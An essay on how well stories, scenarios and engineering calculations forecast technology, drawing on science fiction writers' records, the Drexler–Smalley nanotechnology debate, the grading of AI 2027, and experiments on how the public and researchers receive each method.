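In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

With so few predictions, luck could easily explain the overall gap between Asimov and Heinlein. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap on difficult predictions, where Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. If they were equally good at these, Heinlein would do that badly only about once in 200 tries.

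Karnofsky had a stake in the result. He argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he commissioned the study to answer people who think nobody can predict that far ahead. He and Arb took some sensible precautions. He chose the writers by searching for the phrase "Big Three", and Arb published its data and offered $5 for each correction. But this way of choosing writers may still favour good predictors, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to stay famous.

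A stricter grader would also exclude many of the predictions. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Arb marked as right a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", a claim that no event could have proved wrong. Arb also counted as right Heinlein's 1949 prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, then agreed to call it ambiguous when a reader objected. It looks wrong, because human controllers still direct air traffic.

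Arb excluded fiction, so the study measures how well three novelists predicted outside their stories. It can't show whether writing stories helped them predict. Scoring fiction would be harder, because someone would have to separate the details a writer expected to come true from those he presumably didn't, such as Philip K. Dick's factories that shoot out metal seeds.

Forecasters who weren't novelists have similar records. Reviewers judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* accurate, close to Clarke's figure. Luke Muehlhauser reads the two men as 90 to 95% confident, and so considers them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky also cites two other reviews of old forecasts, with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and says such figures are difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were.

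The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the grader. He has claimed to be right 86% of the time. When other people graded the predictions he made in 1999, they found about as many right as wrong for 2009. For 2019 they judged 52% flatly false, and wrong or mostly wrong predictions outnumbered right or mostly right ones by almost three to one. Some of his successes were also easy, such as his prediction that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, which only required an existing trend to continue. In 2001 he made a bolder prediction that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, and it failed completely.

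### The Moon rocket

Clarke also belonged to the British Interplanetary Society, which designed the solid-fuelled Moon rocket of the late 1930s. Apollo 11 confirmed in 1969 that a rocket could take people to the Moon and bring them back, but the Society's design was a poor description of Apollo. Apollo's main engines burned liquid fuel, and its crews landed in the ocean. Sandberg, describing the study from memory to Hear This Idea, thinks the Society's crew would have landed in Lake Tanganyika in Africa.

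The German V-2 tested the Society's reasoning better than Apollo did. Apollo doesn't prove that the Society's own rocket would have flown, because nobody built that rocket. Before the war, members had to estimate how a large rocket would perform. Afterwards they knew something about how one had performed, and the trip still looked possible in their revised design. If the V-2 had done much worse than theory predicted, they might have had to withdraw their claim two decades before anyone tried to reach the Moon.

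Alan Turing was right about what computers could do but wrong about when they would do it. In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, he proved that a single machine with the right instructions could do any calculation that any machine of its kind could do. By 1948, engineers had built a computer that ran a program stored in its own memory.

In 1950 Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would imitate people so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He expected them to have about a billion bits of memory, which was roughly what an ordinary personal computer had in 2000. But no program could imitate people that well until some two decades later.

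The physicist Gerard O'Neill made a similar mistake. He spent much of the 1970s designing space colonies, and in 1981 he predicted that many would exist by about 2010. None exists, but that is very little evidence about whether his designs are physically sound.

Nobody has built the machines described in Drexler's *Nanosystems* in the 34 years since it was published. The delay is weak evidence against the claim that they are possible, though it doesn't refute it. Suppose a reader in 1992 gave the machines a 50% chance of being possible, and thought that if they were, there was a 30% chance somebody would have built them by now. That reader should now lower the 50% to about 41%. If a chemist found a fatal error in the design, the estimate should fall much further.

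We also remember the Moon rocket partly because people later went to the Moon. A few famous successes can't tell us how often exploratory engineers are right. To find out, someone would have to collect the designs of a whole period, including forgotten ones that relied on mistaken physics.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, the 2021 blog post that led to AI 2027, before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from its first three years, using Arb's categories:

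| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo got 54% of the predictions completely right, or 73% by Karnofsky's rule, which leaves out the ambiguous ones. His success rate fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected when later events depend on earlier ones. The table's totals are sums of its rows and differ slightly from those printed in the evaluation.

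The evaluator spent roughly an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague on AI 2027. Kokotajlo's technical claims seemed more accurate than his claims about society, and he tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do. His results look much better than Asimov's on the same scale, but he was predicting about three years ahead, while Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

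Scott Alexander, another of his colleagues, is more generous. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, though he had predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025. The rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen.

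The post's fame creates a selection problem. Suppose 50 people had written such a story in 2021, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. People would share the successes and forget the failures. Nobody knows how many comparable stories there were or how likely a lucky success was, so it's hard to say how impressive the post's accuracy is.

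AI 2027 is a better test because it was famous before most of the dates in it arrived. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that previous forecasting successes helped inform it. If those successes had been mostly luck, AI 2027 should have done much worse.

### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimate how fast events moved in 2025 compared with the story. A score of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means half as fast. For example, AI companies in the story reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, six months after the scenario came out, so by this simple measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

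Across all the quantitative predictions, they estimate that progress has been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they added that the figure was about 75%, according to a preliminary analysis of newer data. They judge most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The average combines predictions that were too high with others that were too low. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

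The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. The AI Futures Project explains that seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power. Counting every prediction equally would give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project averaged over categories instead, because it thinks computing power is a weaker sign of AI progress than direct evidence of what AI can do. This made its own forecast look worse, which is some evidence of its honesty.

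In another case, the comparison that makes the forecast look better is also defensible. AI's time horizon on coding tasks was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is appropriate for grading the model and the second for grading what readers saw. The authors report both. They also found that AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping when the story began. Much of the evidence for grading this forecast therefore came from the forecasters themselves.

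The qualitative grades are harder to check. AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 AI assistants that use a computer for someone would struggle to become popular, while coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Both happened. It also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the lead was at most about two months. They admit that other passages were easy because they described how companies already trained AI when the scenario came out. They don't rate the difficulty of each prediction or say how many were right. One reader would have given only a B or B- to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because nobody had said how often that was.

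Small differences in the pace matter because the authors use it to adjust their dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that takes 32 to 51 months and ends in mid-2029. At 75%, it takes 28 to 44 months and ends around December 2028. (Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power to delay this further.)

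Outsiders have so far added little to the AI 2027 team's own grading of its predictions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees that AI 2027 was right about agents, which disappointed as consumer products but improved enormously at coding and research. But its estimate that overall progress has run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace comes from the team's grading.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares AI 2027 with other forecasts of the past 18 months and considers it one of the most accurate. He estimates that progress has run at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted, again relying on the AI Futures Project. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical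 problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the result. By Todd's own grading, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and the other two were much too slow.

This is good evidence that Kokotajlo's team understood AI in 2025 better than most forecasters did, but weaker evidence for scenarios as a method. AI advanced unusually fast in those 18 months, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have looked accurate. Kurzweil has that habit, and his predictions did badly in the decade to 2019. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also followed AI full time and built forecasting models, and they might have done as well without writing a story.

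### Two claims that can't share a score

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who in 1939 gave a 30% chance of a Moon landing by 1970 would score (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, while someone who gave it 5% would score about 0.90.

We can't score the British Interplanetary Society this way because it claimed that a trip was possible, without giving a probability that anyone would make one by 1970. Treating "possible" as a 100% forecast would give the Society a perfect score, but it would also count Drexler as wrong for every year that passes without a diamond gear. Both scores would depend on what governments and companies chose to fund, which neither the Society nor Drexler tried to predict.

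Exploratory engineering needs a test that a bad calculation can fail. Counting only the designs that somebody has built isn't such a test, because a working machine proves that its design was possible, but nothing follows from a design that nobody has built. Exploratory engineers would score close to 100% on that count however careless they were.

### A fairer comparison

Such a test could use existing machines whose performance is still secret, such as an experimental battery or drone whose results a company plans to publish in a year. Exploratory engineers would receive the materials and basic layout, and calculate a lower bound on what the machine could do. They would be wrong if it did worse than their bound under the conditions they specified. Because a bound of zero would never be wrong, they would also earn points for getting close to the measured figure. This would test their judgement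 about safety factors within a year, though on machines much less exotic than Drexler's.

To compare the methods as aids to forecasting, researchers could randomly assign 120 people with technical training to four groups. For two weeks, one group would write stories about a set of technologies, another would do engineering calculations, the third would write scenarios backed by calculations, and the fourth would only study past trends. Everyone would then give probabilities for the same kinds of questions about what will happen by specific dates. Random assignment would keep a method from looking better just because better forecasters chose it, and the results would include the groups that forecast badly.

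A test would need about 390 independent predictions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time. Arb could mark only 52 of Asimov's predictions right or wrong. If each group had 30 people and each person answered 40 of 400 questions, each question would get answers from three people in each group.

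Outside graders should set the wording and difficulty of each question before anyone knows the answer, then grade the predictions without knowing which group made them. To test the claim that stories reveal problems trend forecasts miss, each group could also list ten problems it expects a technology to cause, and the graders would later count how many had occurred that the trend group had missed. Most of the questions should concern fields other than AI, because a single surprise like this year's in mathematics could decide dozens of AI questions at once.

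## How researchers receive each method

Researchers usually decide whose work to take seriously without waiting for a track record. People who write about AI futures often assume that researchers will respect a calculation and dismiss a story. Nanotechnology is a good test of whether researchers respect calculations, because Drexler published both a popular vision and a long technical book, and chemists responded.

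### How gray goo outgrew the calculations

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the public to "assemblers", machines that would build things by guiding chemical reactions molecule by molecule. He asked readers to picture one floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be almost 69 billion assemblers. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, but the bottle would run out of chemicals long before then. Drexler used the example to show both how fast doubling is and how a limited supply of materials stops it.

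In a later chapter he warned of tougher machines that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called them "gray goo" to emphasize that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than crabgrass. The idea takes up only two paragraphs and a note, but the magazine *Omni* publicised it that November, and gray goo became far better known than the bottle. Nobody published a quantitative analysis of the danger until Robert Freitas did in 2000, 14 years later. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of killer nanobots, followed in 2002.

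### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's conveyors

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a form of carbon. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that runaway machines were impossible. He thought that talk of them threatened public support for nanotechnology.

He didn't dispute the arithmetic of copying, but he objected that many atoms shift at once during a reaction, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them all. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, so the machine often couldn't release an atom in the right place.

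Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions need only one finger, since the machine can fix one molecule in place and bring the other to it. They argued that neither problem can be a law of nature, because the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins by joining amino acids in a set order, has neither. They also noted that Smalley had assumed an assembler a thousand times faster than the one in *Nanosystems*, fast enough to destroy itself with its own heat.

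*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters between the two men. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that a water-based machine couldn't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

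Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes or roaming robots. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the right molecules together, and the wrong ones would hardly ever meet. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, so chemists depend on some being more reactive than others. The arms wouldn't need fingers to hold each atom, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours. He had calculated that, with suitably chosen molecules, an arm could carry out a million reactions a second as reliably as a computer flips its switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position, the molecules or the target.

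In his last letter, Smalley said that molecules pushed together would react, but usually not in the way you want. He argued that a mechanical arm controls only a few of their movements, whereas an enzyme surrounds them with many atoms that steer them. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably without such help would form "anything but a very, very short list".

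Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was the weaker part of his case. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors by depositing them from a vapour. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler says that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim about water, although some endorsed Smalley's conclusions.

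The short list is a better objection, because Drexler assumes that enough suitable molecules exist when he writes "suitably chosen." An exploratory engineer needs only one design that works, so even a short list would be enough if it included every reaction needed to make the factory's own parts. Neither man settled in the letters whether it would. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas in detail. That may be true, but chemists could reasonably withhold belief until somebody demonstrated the reactions.

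### What the National Research Council decided

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules join up by themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice. The council's committee found the method feasible for materials and simple devices, then considered the harder question of whether factories like Drexler's could work.

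The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) accepted that the case for these factories rests on established science. It placed the work outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build soon. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. But the committee thought nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such factories would manage, how fast they would run, how much energy they would waste or how often they would make mistakes. It also said that most researchers in the field considered such predictions premature, though it cited no survey.

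The error rate shows why the committee wanted experiments. Drexler's assembler arm contains about 4 million atoms. Suppose a factory places them one at a time and makes one mistake per million atoms (an invented figure). The average arm will contain four mistakes, and about 2% of arms will be perfect. With one mistake per billion, 99.6% will be perfect. A factory can make up for slow arms by using more of them, but if it makes a thousand times more mistakes than planned, it may produce mostly scrap. Drexler proposed redundancy so that the system would tolerate failed parts, but a designer needs to know the error rate to decide how much is enough.

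In 2000 one group had already used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms, to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. This showed that mechanical control could produce the intended result at least once, but not that it could do so a billion times without a mistake. The National Research Council recommended funding more experiments to test the theory. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, called this "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC".

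Drexler's calculations got his ideas considered but not generally accepted. Even Hanson, a friendly critic, thinks they don't establish a date. Calculations without experiments are most convincing when they use quantities that other people have already measured, such as the strength of a material. They are least convincing when they depend on a quantity that nobody has measured and that further calculation can't supply, such as the error rate of a machine that doesn't exist.

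Smalley responded better to Drexler's popular book, *Engines of Creation*, than to his technical one, *Nanosystems*. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology. *Nanosystems* came out the next year, and he still thought that Drexler lived in "a pretend world". Researchers therefore don't always respect calculations more than visions.

It's hard to know how chemists would have treated the calculations if they hadn't heard of gray goo. Smalley had a reason besides chemistry to call the machines impossible, since the public wouldn't fear machines that couldn't be built. In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term, because the fear it caused had interfered with research on nanotechnology that doesn't copy itself. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needs to build a self-copying machine that could get out of control.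 *Nanosystems* had already described a desktop factory with its machines fixed in place, but by then people had been picturing the goo for years.

### Is AI 2027 bad fiction or a bad forecast?

Researchers disagreed about AI 2027, which combines calculations with a thriller. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, recommended it in a comment displayed on its website. He said that nobody has a crystal ball, but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

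Bengio and Marcus disagree less than it seems, because Bengio recommended the scenario as a source of questions, while Marcus judged it as a forecast. Marcus also praised its aim of getting people to act and said its authors are worth listening to.

Some objections to AI 2027 would disappear if the team rewrote it as a plain technical report, and others would not:

| Objection | Would it apply to a plain report? |
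|---|---|
| The thriller style makes an unlikely future feel likely | No |
| Graphs and citations make a story look like science | No |
| Nobody explains how to build the later AI systems | Yes |
| AI systems can't generate good training data on many subjects | Yes |
| AI companies have often missed their own deadlines | Yes |
| Too many unlikely things have to happen on time | Yes |

All of these come from Marcus. In his point about training data, for example, he objects to a claim. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-2 improves by learning from data that other copies of it produce. Marcus says this works for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check a made-up answer about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. Kaveh and Pethokoukis also object to claims, Kaveh about missing physics and Pethokoukis about economic growth.

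Marcus thinks the style sometimes hides a gap in the argument. Where readers might expect to learn how Agent-3 works, they learn instead that the President has seen it in a briefing. He thanks the novelist Ewan Morrison for helping him spot such devices. A writer for the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 had been calling AI 2027 "bad fan fiction", but decided that this was unfair to fan fiction and that the real fault was presenting it as science or serious policy advice.

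A calculation can also seem more authoritative than it should. Marcus supposes that the scenario requires eight independent events, gives each a 5% chance, which he calls generous, and multiplies them to get about one in 26 billion. If each chance were 50%, the answer would be one in 256, which is 100 million times higher. He has no data for any of the eight figures, so the result looks like a measurement but only reflects how he feels about the scenario.

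Events can settle objections to a forecast's claims, but not whether a serious forecast should read like a thriller. Marcus doubted in 2025 that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year, and AI 2027's own team later found that AI had sped up research less than they predicted. When Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast, Marcus took it as confirmation and wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. The team has since returned its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

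Marcus treats the team's technical work with more respect than its story. He calls the appendix on superhuman coding thoughtful and finds it a decent argument that such an AI could arrive in 2027, though not that it will. This fits the belief that calculation earns respect. But equations also give a specialist more to find fault with, and titotal, who read the code behind the same forecast, attacked it at much greater length than Marcus attacked the story.

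### Scenarios in computer science

Computer scientists are generally willing to publish stories about the future. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. They were selected from 555 records, dated January 2015 to January 2025, in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. The number of such papers averaged two a year from 2015 to 2020, then rose to 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59.

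They sorted the papers by main purpose:

| Purpose | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what users and other affected people need and value | 22 | 37% |
| Helping marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 | 20% |
| Provoking ethical reflection | 10 | 17% |
| Anticipating threats and risks | 10 | 17% |
| Exploring reactions to new technologies | 5 | 8% |

Most of these researchers use scenarios to find out what people think, not to predict what will happen. One team had journalists play a *Dungeons & Dragons*-style game to learn what they wanted from a tool for detecting deepfakes. Another team used scenarios to help people foresee harms from AI. One participant in that study said clients hated how abstract other AI ethics tools were and would love this one.

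The papers rarely call their method fiction. Thirty-three mainly use the term "speculative design", and only two use "speculative fiction". The writers may prefer "speculative design" because it sounds more respectable, or just because many of them are designers.

Barnett and colleagues see room for more work on regulation and policy. Non-experts helped write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of the papers in their sample, but had real control over the project in only five. The search left out journals in law, ethics, social science and futures studies, where scenarios are common. Barnett's team use the method themselves, and their sample includes some of their own work.

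The review shows that peer reviewers accept such papers, but not how often they reject them or how much they respect the ones they accept. The same reviewers might not welcome AI 2027, because a story about superintelligence requires much larger assumptions than a story about a voice assistant for older people.

### What AI researchers read

Fiction can influence researchers who would never cite it. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in how researchers chose what to study, chose a career, formed a community, explained their work to others, thought about ethics and imagined the societies that AI might bring about.

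One interviewee wanted to work on robots because of Isaac Asimov's stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their research ideas. A third, who works on computers that respond to emotion, said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. One major research centre has communal areas named after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she should read them.

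Dillon (2022) says in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that stories very rarely influence scientists directly, by giving them an idea to build. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a radio magazine, though people often credit his fiction. His fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to spend six months trying to design something similar with scientists at a national laboratory, but they failed. Minsky had also contributed to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) cites as an example of science influencing fiction.

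Twenty interviews in one country can't show how common any of this is, and people may misremember what influenced them. Dillon calls for larger studies. She also worries that a shared canon written mostly by white British and American men could make some researchers feel that they don't belong.

Researchers can enjoy science fiction and still avoid sounding like it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he wanted to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He thought that a science fiction tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously, even when the claims are sound. Yet he took his title from a poem and ended by discussing a novel by Banks. The essay is evidence of what one leading figure in AI expects, but it can't show that he is right, since nobody knows how readers would have received the same essay if it had sounded more like science fiction.

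### The same claim in two forms

An experiment could test whether AI researchers judge a claim differently when it appears in a story rather than a technical note. The experimenters would take one claim, such as Binder's calculation that automated industry could double about once a year, and write it up in both forms at the same length, with the story giving the same figures in endnotes. They would also write a second version of each with a serious mistake in the arithmetic. AI researchers would each read one of the four texts, assigned at random, then rate how plausible the claim was and list any errors they found.

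If the story scored lower even when its figures were correct, readers would be marking it down for its form. If they missed the mistake more often in the technical note, they would be trusting the note because of how it looked. On a seven-point scale where ratings typically vary by 1.5 points, the test would need about 280 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the two forms. It would need about four times as many to show whether form changes how much a mistake lowers the rating. The versions should all be anonymous, because anyone who recognised Drexler's or Kokotajlo's name would already have an opinion.

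## How the public and policymakers receive each method

In many experiments, mostly with the general public and mostly about health, communication researchers have shown some people a story and others statistics or nothing, then asked them all what they think. The results provide weaker evidence than one might expect that a good story persuades better than a good argument.

### Stories against statistics

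*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 randomised comparisons that tested films, television and radio dramas on 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of them, the comparison group received no message or an unrelated one. The stories moved attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations and beliefs by 0.32 in the direction the story favoured. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a story would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 61% of it. The effects were about as large after a delay as they were immediately. Dramas made mainly to entertain didn't differ clearly in their effects from those made to educate.

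Stories are therefore more persuasive than no message, but someone choosing between a scenario and a technical report needs to know whether a story is more persuasive than the same information in another form. Only 14 of the comparisons tested this, and the stories' advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Ma and Nan (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, which examined 30 earlier reviews. Stories did better than most alternatives, but the evidence was mixed when the alternative was statistics.

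The results may be mixed because stories and statistics affect different things. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that in health messages, statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories about the environment raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics had a less consistent effect on attitudes and worked better when the figures were local.

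Lessons from health campaigns are hard to apply to AI. People who see a health campaign can get vaccinated, but readers of AI 2027 have no equally obvious action to take. If stories mainly affect what people intend to do, they may be less useful for AI than for health.

The medium may matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies of 9,330 people and found an average correlation of 0.063 between receiving a story and being persuaded, which accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in persuasion. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. AI 2027 is mainly text, though its website also has a recording and a video.

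None of these experiments measure whether people would choose to read the message, because the researchers give it to everyone. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract a larger and more varied audience. A scenario with 100 readers for every person who opens its research supplements will change more minds than the supplements do, even if it is only half as persuasive.

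### Killer robots and doomsday headlines

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the phrase and science fiction affect opinion in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and summarised the results for Good Authority. They asked everyone which science fiction films and shows they had seen, half the sample before the questions about the weapons and half after. Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder of science fiction made a significant difference overall. People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition.

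The survey could have missed a small effect. Comparing 500 people with another 500 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, but the average effect in the review of health stories is equivalent to about 0.13. The result for science fiction fans is also hard to interpret, because people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may differ from other people in many ways. Their reaction to the reminder is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter decided at random who would get it.

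Fiction can also change what people consider justified. In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce their trust in politics. A story about AI could conceivably have the same effect without changing anyone's estimate of the danger, and a survey measuring only perceived risk would not detect it.

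Critics often complain that AI doom stories distract people from present harms, such as biased software and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none.

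The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

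The experiments showed no consistent sign that headlines about AI catastrophe distract readers from present harms. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

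The survey is good evidence of what people say after reading a few headlines, but not of how they would respond after an hour with AI 2027, or of whether politicians get distracted. A committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same afternoon for one on biased hiring software, even though a survey respondent can worry about both.

Worry may not lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the warning and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a headline can make someone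 rate a danger higher without giving them a reason to call their representative.

### What a range does to trust

People who publish forecasts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In one text, an official report put unemployment in Britain at 1,484,000 people. Some readers saw only that figure, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

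Pooled over the four online experiments, the effects on trust, in standard deviations, were:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A central figure with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Expressing uncertainty in words reduced trust much more than expressing it in numbers. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but didn't significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

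Even a very wide range did little harm to readers' trust if a central figure came with it. In one experiment, some readers were told that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted the number about as much as readers who saw no range. Trust was lower when the range appeared without the central figure. Forecasters who follow this example would publish a median with a range, as many already do.

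However, readers also paid little attention to the width of the range. In another experiment, halving or doubling it did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had no way to tell whether a range was wide. If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, a range of three years and a range of 30 years might give them much the same impression.

All the numbers in these experiments concerned the past or present. Someone could in principle have counted the unemployed exactly, unlike the years until superintelligence. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people generally dislike uncertainty about the future when they make decisions, so a range around a forecast date might reduce trust more than a range around a statistic. Even readers who trust a forecast completely may leave out the range when they repeat it.

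### A president, a vice president and a stock market

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. By the usual account, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that June and then asked his top general whether anyone could break in like that. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

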